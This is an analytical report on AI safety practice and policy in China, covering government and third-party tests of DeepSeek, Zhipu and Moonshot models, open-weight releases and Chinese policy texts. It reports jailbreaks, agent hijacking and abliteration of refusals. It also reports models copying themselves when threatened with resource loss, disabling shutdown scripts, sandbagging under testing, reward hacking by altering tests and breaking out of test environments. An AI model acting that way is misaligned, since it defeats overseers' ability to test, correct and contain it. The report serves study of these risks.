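In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. These results cover American models too, so they don't show how Chinese companies in particular are doing. But they fit the July 2025 version of the Chinese industry pledge, which added a promise about misuse and dropped a reference to "uncontrollable elements". Developers can also reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests, but nobody has a comparably simple fix for a model that deceives its testers.

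By 12 August the risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, so new tests may explain part of the increase. But part of it is probably real, since other testers also found that Chinese models were rapidly getting better at cyberattacks that summer.

### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

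CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published the most quoted test of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from its parent agency, NIST, the testers compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test they sent openly malicious requests using a common "jailbreak", wording meant to make a model ignore its safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of the requests, and the American models with 8 percent.

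The testers also ran the models as agents and tried to divert them from their tasks with malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those based on leading American models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The American government presented these results politically. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The testers also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. CAISI's superiors clearly wanted a result like the 94 percent figure, though that doesn't make it wrong.

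TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the model weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so the test left out any filters that DeepSeek adds for its customers. This makes the test a fair measure of what an attacker can do with a downloaded model, but a less fair measure of how carefully DeepSeek runs its chatbot.

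In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department criticises the US government for publishing its test results too slowly. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. The public didn't see a comparison until R1 was eight months old. All three DeepSeek models in the study are now badly out of date, so the 94 percent figure can't be treated as a fact about DeepSeek in December 2026.

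But a later model had the same weakness. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in 2026, refused every harmful request made directly but complied with nearly all of them after a simple jailbreak.

### Tests of newer models

Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026, did better in some ways. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it refused most of 30 cyber requests with an obviously malicious purpose, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. They also tried 31 public methods of hijacking agents, and none worked. The model answered fewer sensitive questions about biology than other Chinese models, though many more than the American ones.

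Then the testers gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, without saying that they meant any harm. Each task ran for up to 300 steps, and the model never refused. Professional security testers make the same requests for good reasons, so a model that always refused would be useless to them. But a criminal can make these requests too, and can avoid a refusal by not mentioning the purpose.

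Two weeks after that assessment, UK AISI and CAISI found the same gap in Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks or carrying out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts it completed an entire simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two best American models had done this in six and seven of ten attempts, but the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users can't remove.

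The British and American governments published these results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing K3's weights. Moonshot released the weights anyway. It may have reasoned that K3 was well behind the best American models and that the simulated network had no active defenders. But it knew that its safeguards had failed a test by two governments, and this isn't known to have delayed the release.

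GLM-5.3 followed in August. Irregular, an AI security firm, found that the model completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

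Anthropic researchers published the harshest assessment of GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells access to closed models, so it benefits from this conclusion. But the result is consistent with what government testers had found for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

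Chinese testers have reached similar conclusions. In 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and the models rejected fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced jailbreaks, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT had no reason to make Chinese models look bad, so American bias can't be the main explanation for the poor results in foreign tests.

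CAICT has since launched a round of safety evaluations for 2026. But ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, points out that CAICT has anonymised most of the results it has published. Customers therefore can't identify and avoid the two high-risk models, and the developers aren't embarrassed, though the ministry can presumably find out which models they are.

### What the companies disclose

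Zhipu promised in Seoul to test for severe risks and report on how its safety measures were working. But when it released GLM-5.2, it published scores for coding and none for cyberattacks, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI, an American agency, noted these gaps and published its own scores three weeks later.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did no better in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index. Both ignored the institute's survey, as did xAI and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Zhipu answered it. Yet AI Safety in China reported that in 2025 an employee of DeepSeek and an employee of Alibaba co-wrote an article in *Science* with Chinese legal scholars, urging developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier models.

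DeepSeek has since done something closer to what the article recommended. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests. DeepSeek did not review the findings and had no veto. The two agreed on the fee in advance so that it wouldn't depend on the outcome.

This is a better signal than DeepSeek's signature on the industry pledge, because a company that expected terrible results would be reluctant to give up control over their publication. But Concordia AI presumably hopes for more commissions from Chinese developers, so it has some reason to be gentle. If the number in the model's name is a date, the assessment also appeared more than three months after the model was ready, and a report published after a release can warn users but can't stop them from getting the model.

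DeepSeek has also worked on "reward hacking", according to an October issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. This happens when a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted, for example by altering the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code. Reward hacking matters for loss of control because a model that learns to fool its graders may later fool its supervisors. But customers also dislike coding agents that cheat, so DeepSeek would have a good commercial reason to work on the problem even if nobody there worried about catastrophe.

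The same issue reported ByteDance's new safety department. The department's value depends on whether it can delay a release when the product team objects, and ByteDance isn't known to have delayed one. Many departments with "safety" in their name mostly handle illegal content, which Chinese law already requires companies to filter.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

The most detailed Chinese work on severe risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed and not a company. Under its risk framework, testers sort models into three zones. A model in the green zone is safe enough for routine use with monitoring. One that crosses a "yellow line", an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. One that crosses a red line is too dangerous, and its developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

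In the first round of tests, in 2025, the laboratory placed every model it evaluated in the green or yellow zone. In February it published an updated report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), with more advice on how developers can reduce the risks. Like the Seoul commitments, the framework contains a rule for stopping, but the laboratory can't apply it to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

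Its researchers got more worrying results when they tested 21 language models as agents to see whether the models would copy themselves without permission. In one scenario, a surge in demand threatened the service that the agent ran. In another, the agent was about to lose computing resources. The researchers checked whether each model concluded that it had to act, decided to copy itself, made a working copy and confirmed that the copy had achieved its purpose. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

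By 2025, some of these models had arguably crossed the red line on replication that scientists drew in Beijing, if that line is read strictly. The researchers created situations that gave the models a reason to replicate, so the result doesn't mean that models were escaping in ordinary use. The work shows that a Chinese state-backed laboratory looks for evidence of loss of control and publishes what it finds, even though its results cover many of the models Chinese industry depends on.

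### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company gave a small group of partners access first and said it would release the model publicly in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

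The plan closely resembles the delayed releases that scientists had called for in the IDAIS declaration in London four months earlier. It also resembles Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had given selected defenders access to its Mythos Preview model in April, and Reuters noticed that Zhipu's announcement echoed Anthropic's language. Anthropic's example probably influenced Zhipu more than the declaration did, since the two companies compete directly. If so, Chinese companies may copy visible American safety practices quite quickly, at least when doing so requires little of them.

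It is hard to say how much the two-week delay hurt Zhipu. Its shares fell by nearly 4 percent that Friday, but eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes an analyst who was worried about the company's rising losses, not the release date. GLM-5.2 had come out only 59 days earlier, so two weeks is about a quarter of the time between models. Still, Zhipu could announce its results at once, serve its partners and go on training the next model, and holding back a model because it is too good at hacking is also good publicity.

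The delay gave defenders a little time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. But after a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and millions of users have to install it, which often takes much longer than two weeks.

NIST confirms that Zhipu later published the weights. In September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Anthropic's researchers found its safeguards easy to bypass. Zhipu had kept its promise to wait, but either it hadn't strengthened the safeguards much or they were never going to be strong enough. The "trusted access" programme has a similar problem, because Zhipu can check who uses the sensitive functions on its own service but not who runs a downloaded copy.

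At the end of October, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Moonshot had curbed offensive cyber use of Kimi. By then outsiders had been able to download K3 for months, and the new limits could not affect their copies. The curbs may still matter for Moonshot's later models, and they will inconvenience attackers who lack the hardware to run K3 themselves.

These two cases seem to be the only public ones in which a leading Chinese developer limited or delayed access to a model for safety reasons. Such restrictions aren't by themselves a slowdown. No Chinese company is known to have withheld a finished model altogether or stopped a training run for safety reasons.

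### Why open weights make later restraint harder

A company that keeps a model's weights private can still restrict or withdraw the model after release. If GLM-5.3 had existed only on Zhipu's servers, Zhipu could have tightened the model's safeguards in September, limited it to verified users or switched it off. Once the weights were public, Zhipu could only make better choices about later models.

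Publishing the weights also lets users remove the safeguards. CAISI mentions "abliteration", a method of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. CAISI's testers left the refusals in place, so their results understate how much help a determined attacker could get. Better training against jailbreaks is useful, but it can't stop people from editing the weights.

Open releases also limit what a slowdown could achieve. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop training more capable models, other groups could still improve published ones by training them further on specialised tasks or connecting them to better tools, both of which take far less computing power than building a model from scratch. The most capable published model therefore sets a minimum level of ability that no later agreement can lower, and each more capable open release raises that minimum.

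Closed models delay this process but do not prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. Defenders have roughly that long after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before it reaches one that anyone can download.

Kimi K3's size limits the danger somewhat. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at one byte each it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people can use it only through a company with a data centre, and governments can regulate such companies. But a well-funded criminal group can rent the hardware, and smaller models keep getting better.

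Releasing models openly makes a slowdown easier to verify, because foreign governments can measure a released model's capabilities without permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. They couldn't do this with a model that a Chinese company had trained but not released, so inspectors would still need access to data centres.

### The Chinese case for publishing weights

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers argue security teams can inspect, modify and run open-weight models for defensive work. Zhipu says an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. The argument is supported by an incident in summer 2026, when Hugging Face defended itself with an open Chinese model.

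Defenders benefit more from a model if they get it well before attackers do. If both get it on the same day, an attacker needs to find only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to fix all the important ones. Helping defenders is therefore a good reason to publish weights eventually, but a rather poor reason to publish them within two weeks.

Another argument for open models is that they give more people access to AI. A university in a poor country can adapt an open model without depending on a foreign company that may raise its prices or cut off access. In a podcast episode, *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), Tsinghua's CISS discussed how far open models can serve as global public goods. This benefit is real, and people who worry only about misuse tend to ignore it. But developers could preserve most of this benefit while withholding the few models with the most dangerous abilities.

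The companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it ran out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American. Publishing the weights let other companies host the model for customers Moonshot couldn't serve. The chip shortage that slows Chinese training therefore also encourages open releases.

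Open releases also benefit Beijing. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that they have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and made China look generous while American companies keep even their older models closed. It infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptably risky. Xi encouraged open source at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, the day after K3's release. But AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, explains that his words were a broad slogan about sharing technology and don't guarantee that the best models will stay open.

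Companies already keep some models closed. Alibaba did so with Qwen-3.7, though if Wagner is right about GLM-5.3, Alibaba didn't publicly give safety as the reason. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggests that limits on open models may now be necessary. A Chinese developer could evidently stop publishing its best weights without technical difficulty, but it would lose users, goodwill and free help with hosting. Because of these losses, withholding a strong model's weights on safety grounds would be one of the more convincing signs that a Chinese company takes safety seriously.

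### Do companies that sign behave better?

The table compares four leading developers. The pledges are the Seoul commitments of 2024 and those of the Chinese industry alliance AIIA.

| Company | Pledges signed | Most cautious known act | Evidence of weak safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu | Seoul and AIIA | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks | Simple techniques usually defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards |
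| DeepSeek | AIIA | Commissioned an assessment it couldn't veto | Simple jailbreaks nearly always worked on V4 Pro |
| Alibaba | AIIA | An employee co-wrote a call for more caution | No published framework, no answer to the 2026 survey |
| Moonshot | Neither | Curbed offensive cyber use of Kimi | Published K3 after its safeguards failed government tests |

Companies that sign more safety commitments don't clearly behave better. Zhipu has signed the most, and its founder and chief executive have both signed IDAIS statements. Zhipu was the first to delay releasing its weights for safety reasons and the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. But it also published the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks, with safeguards that barely worked. Moonshot, which signed neither pledge, later restricted the same kind of misuse. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul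 text, yet its independent assessment goes further than any Zhipu is known to have commissioned.

Zhipu is the only one of the four companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so comparing signatories with non-signatories means comparing Zhipu with the other three. Zhipu also differs from them in other ways. It grew out of Tsinghua University, which employs many of the scientists who warn about AI, and it has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. Its contacts or investors might explain its behaviour just as well as its signature.

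Including foreign companies adds only a little evidence. Of the nine developers in the 2026 index, seven had signed in Seoul, and five of those answered the survey. The two that had not signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not answer. Even if signing had nothing to do with answering, there would be a one-in-six chance that both were among the four companies that did not answer, so this is weak evidence that signatories are more open. Answering a survey is also much easier than delaying a model's release.

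The sample also covers only a small share of Chinese models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Foreign testers examine the handful that are strong enough to worry them, and almost nobody outside China knows how the other developers test their models.

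## How much of the scientists' language reached Chinese policy

China has so many AI developers that only the state could make all of them test for severe risks or withhold a dangerous model. Since 2023, Chinese state documents and leaders' speeches have used more and more of the vocabulary of the scientists who sign IDAIS statements, including "loss of control" and, since September 2026, "recursive self-improvement". The latter means AI systems building better AI systems with little human help.

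Officials used some of these phrases before the first dialogue, and sometimes they and the scientists were reacting to the same events, so the shared language doesn't prove that the scientists persuaded their government. A government can also accept the scientists' description of a danger without doing anything they ask for.

### Phrases that are older than the dialogues

The phrase Chinese leaders repeat most is that AI must always remain under human control. Singer and colleagues point out that it was already in the 2021 ethical norms. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that published those norms, so an expert committee probably helped bring the phrase into use, two years before Chinese and Western scientists first met at Ditchley Park.

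Some of the strongest official language also came early. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", a line MIRI quotes in its memo. Zeng Yi gave his warning about extinction at the same meeting.

The foreign ministry published its Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, the last day of the Ditchley meeting. The scientists released their statement 11 days later, so it can't have shaped the Initiative. The ministry supported UN talks about an international institution to govern AI, which fits the scientists' wish for coordination. But it didn't propose red lines or compulsory audits, or say when a developer would have to stop. The Initiative is a diplomatic proposal and doesn't bind anyone, including Chinese companies. Neither does the Bletchley Declaration,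 which China signed two weeks after publishing the Initiative and which mentions "catastrophic" harm from frontier models.

### The party puts AI safety on its agenda

In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social goals for five years. Its decision included "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The scientists, who had presented their red lines to officials in Beijing four months earlier, had asked for national regulation of this kind. A plenum decision is an instruction to the party and the government, but it does not itself impose duties on companies.

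The decision didn't specify which risks the system should cover, so officials worried about unemployment and officials worried about losing control of AI could both find support in its wording. It put the goal next to public safety problems such as pandemics, while the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in the People's Daily that the goal called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

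In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject, and Zheng Nanning briefed the members. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Three months later, at the Shanghai conference, Zheng warned about AI that runs its own training. Concordia AI notes that Zheng had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before then.

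Zheng's session with the Politburo is the most direct known route from a worried scientist to China's leaders, but outsiders don't know what Zheng said there. Zheng may have spent the session on chips and industrial uses, or may have become worried only afterwards.

The list of monitoring, warning and emergency response has since become a stock phrase. Xi Jinping and the organisers of the World AI Conference both used it in July 2026, and the standards committee TC260 put it into the principles of its new safety framework in September. In this case the wording seems to have come from the Politburo. It resembles the early-warning thresholds and tripwires that the IDAIS signatories proposed in Venice, but the signatories wanted a warning to trigger duties for the developer, while the Chinese phrase doesn't specify who has to do what after a warning.

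### Who built CnAISDA, and what it can do

The scientists' most visible success is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer and colleagues trace it to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes and some Chinese experts began to want a Chinese counterpart. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark raised the subject. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month.

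After the plenum, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes, and several websites claimed to represent the Chinese institute. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the UN naming a national research network, but nothing official followed until February 2025, when CnAISDA debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Singer and colleagues credit Zeng, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying with building it, and all four have signed IDAIS statements.

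Singer and colleagues think the government agreed mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, where other countries were starting to send their safety institutes. A network of existing institutions also let it avoid choosing a winner among them, and it didn't have to impose any safety requirements on Chinese companies. CCID, an industrial development body under the industry ministry, is a surprising member because it has little to do with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that its job may be to provide support services or to argue for development.

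CnAISDA got almost no resources. In mid-2025 it had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. The British institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA doesn't test models, although members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory do, and it has no known power to make companies submit them. Its name also varies with the audience, putting "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

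IDAIS's influence is clearest in the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris. It calls for scientists and governments to agree on "risks and red lines" and to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Venice signatories had proposed such thresholds five months earlier. The Chinese version is vaguer and calls for early warning about such systems without mentioning thresholds. Both versions also support giving the world the means to curb the spread of dangerous models. That goal is awkward for China, whose companies publish the weights of so many models. In an article about the launch, Fu defended open models against Yoshua Bengio's criticism, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

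The scientists' terms reached an organisation that the government supports, but not yet a government document. In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary on safety, where Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, including shared safety tests and an exchange of information about threats. MIRI attributes the plan to the foreign ministry, but Concordia AI notes that it came out under the conference's name and that no government body has publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

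### Three versions of TC260's framework

The scientists' concerns appear in most detail in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee TC260 has issued a version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in the first version. According to The Straits Times, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. Scientists had listed both copying and power seeking as red lines in a statement they signed in Beijing six months earlier. But Western researchers had written about the same dangers for years, so TC260 could have learned of them without the Beijing statement.

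The second version, from September 2025, added a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence before the attempt to gain power. It also made preventing loss of control a principle of the framework. A commentary on the CAC's website later said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. TC260 also acknowledged that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this acknowledgment a significant step but found the remedy unsatisfying, because TC260 proposed only a stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from such models.

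TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The committee had previously treated self-improvement as a distant possibility, but in the preface it writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency towards recursive improvement, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape their control. Zheng had said much the same 14 months earlier.

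TC260 also describes models that altered or disabled a script meant to shut them down, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles the incident in the summer when an OpenAI agent got into Hugging Face's systems, though TC260 names no company.

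Together, these passages cover the dangers behind at least four of the five Beijing red lines: self-improvement, the unauthorised pursuit of resources, autonomous cyberattacks and deception. The Beijing signatories wanted developers to prove that a system would not cross the lines. In its preface, TC260 instead recommends attention and vigilance towards recursive improvement, and in its principles it calls for research towards agreed norms on catastrophic risks. A laboratory could follow this advice and still let its models train their successors, as long as it watched them closely.

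TC260's text is also only guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when dealing with companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). In a longer version of the interview (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), the interviewer mentioned red lines in the framework, but these concern how people download and use open-source models.

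*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the launch by the state media outlet 央广网, points to a weakness in enforcement. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China still urgently needed regular professional tests of models' safeguards, and tests for tampering with training data and open-source components. Another expert described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If regulators made this system compulsory for severe risks, it would come close to the audits that IDAIS has called for since 2023.

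Some in the state system rank these dangers lower than the framework's preface might suggest. In late 2025 AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. A few months earlier, two CAICT experts had signed the Shanghai IDAIS statement, which warned that some existing systems already undermined their creators' control. Either the two didn't convince their employer, or the priority has since changed. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

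### Xi's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. He said that China and other countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi had raised it with the Politburo in January, but in a discussion of future technologies in general.

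Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks. TC260 sorts risks the same way, and according to Wen it focused more on secondary ones in the second version of its framework. A standards committee's vocabulary may therefore have reached the country's leader in less than a year. But the same officials may have helped with both texts, or both may have drawn on an older document.

Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by "control" as Western safety researchers do. The day before the speech, the party's top theory journal published an essay that Arcesati reads as treating human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgment and power. Leaders with that concern might restrict chatbots that weaken people's judgment but give little attention to a model that deceives its testers.

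Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor, thinks Beijing began to talk more about safety because Chinese models were approaching the frontier. Existential risk seemed distant while they lagged, but now a Chinese laboratory could produce a dangerous system. China also wants foreign customers and governments to see it as responsible. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

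A leader's speech creates no legal duties, but officials and companies treat it as direction. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more tests of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Schaefer also read it as a sign that China wasn't ready to give up open source.

At the end of the conference, the organisers asked "global leading AI enterprises" to "advance R&D with prudence", according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). This is about as close as an official Chinese text came to asking for a slowdown before the American calls of September. The request follows a warning about threats to power grids and banks. The models most capable of such attacks at the time were American, so the organisers may well have had Anthropic and OpenAI in mind more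 than Moonshot, which had just announced Kimi K3.

### What Chinese companies have to do

China has something like the registration system that the Ditchley signatories demanded, but for a different purpose. Under the generative AI rules of 2023, a company whose public service can influence opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the CAC. Because the rules exempt systems that aren't offered to the public, they don't require a company to report a training run, however large, or an extremely capable model that it keeps in the laboratory.

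A general AI law could close this gap, but there is no official draft. The State Council planned one in 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from its plan for 2025. Legal scholars have written several drafts. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published one in 2023 that would have required a permit to develop or provide any type of AI on a list of risky types, which is close to what IDAIS participants have called for. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into legislation.

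For now the government prefers to add AI to existing laws. AI Safety in China describes the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law as mainly a policy signal with no new obligations for developers. In guidelines on AI agents issued in May 2026, the CAC and other bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and said that users should keep the final decision. These sensible requests would help keep today's agents under control, but developers could meet them without delaying a more capable model.

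Courts can make companies pay damages after something has gone wrong. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under a recent opinion of the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a generative AI program is liable for harm only if it was at fault. Providers of more autonomous systems have a greater duty of care. Liability gives developers some reason to be careful, but damages are of little use after a catastrophe, and IDAIS wanted developers to show that a system is safe before anyone gets hurt.

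The export controls that the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026 would have more force. The ministry began preparing them before the American calls to slow down. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reported that it had led closed-door talks since June with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. It would control the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explained that companies must register exports of the listed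 technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. Licensing could give officials a chance to stop a dangerous model from spreading, as CnAISDA's Paris document suggested. But a computing cluster can't help a terrorist the way a published model can, so its place on the list suggests Beijing also wants to keep valuable know-how at home. In its headline, Concordia AI called the draft "not the end of open weight". The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests the government may later treat open-weight models differently depending on their risk.

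| Text | Legal force | Closest IDAIS demand | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Diplomatic proposal | An international body | Red lines |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding | Registration and assessment | Training runs and unreleased models |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Instruction to party and government | National oversight of AI safety | Which risks it covers |
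| TC260's framework, 2024 to 2026 | Advice | Recognition of most red-line dangers | Any power to enforce it |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Political direction | Early warning and human control | Duties for developers |
| Export controls, October 2026 | Draft, with registration already required | Limits on the spread of dangerous models | Limits on training and on use in China |

### What the government pays for

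China's targets for AI development and adoption are much more precise than its safety goals. The national AI plan of 2017, which MIRI cites as an early sign of China's willingness to discuss governance, also set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for "AI Plus", its programme to bring AI into every part of the economy. Adoption of smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. TC260's latest framework singles out loss of control over agents.

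Spending also appears to favour AI development over safety. In May 2024, two months before the plenum called for AI safety oversight, the state set up the third phase of its chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Cities compete to attract developers too. Lawfare mentions local government subsidies and a Beijing programme that gives out vouchers for computing power. CnAISDA, by comparison, had no visible budget.

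Safety documents contain the same priorities. In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls innovation the first priority and recommends regulatory "sandboxes", where companies can make mistakes under supervision. The framework also lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off the supply of chips and software. The chair's statement of the July conference begins with innovation, AI Plus and open source, and gets to human control in its seventh point.

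None of this proves that the government's concern about safety is insincere. The American and British governments also fund both AI development and safety institutes. But a slowdown would put China's adoption targets at risk, and provincial officials whose careers depend on growth would have reason to resist it.

### Did the scientists change the government's mind?

One reason to think scientists persuaded Chinese policymakers is their access to them. Scientists who worry about losing control of AI advise the State Council and have met Politburo members, and Zheng briefed the whole Politburo. A guest on ChinaTalk said in May 2026 that safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, largely because the technology had advanced, but also because groups within China had raised the issue and got some attention from leaders.

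The warnings also appear in texts for Chinese readers, which would be unnecessary if the government only wanted to impress foreigners. In mid-November 2026 the party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The *Qiushi* article didn't call for slowing down.

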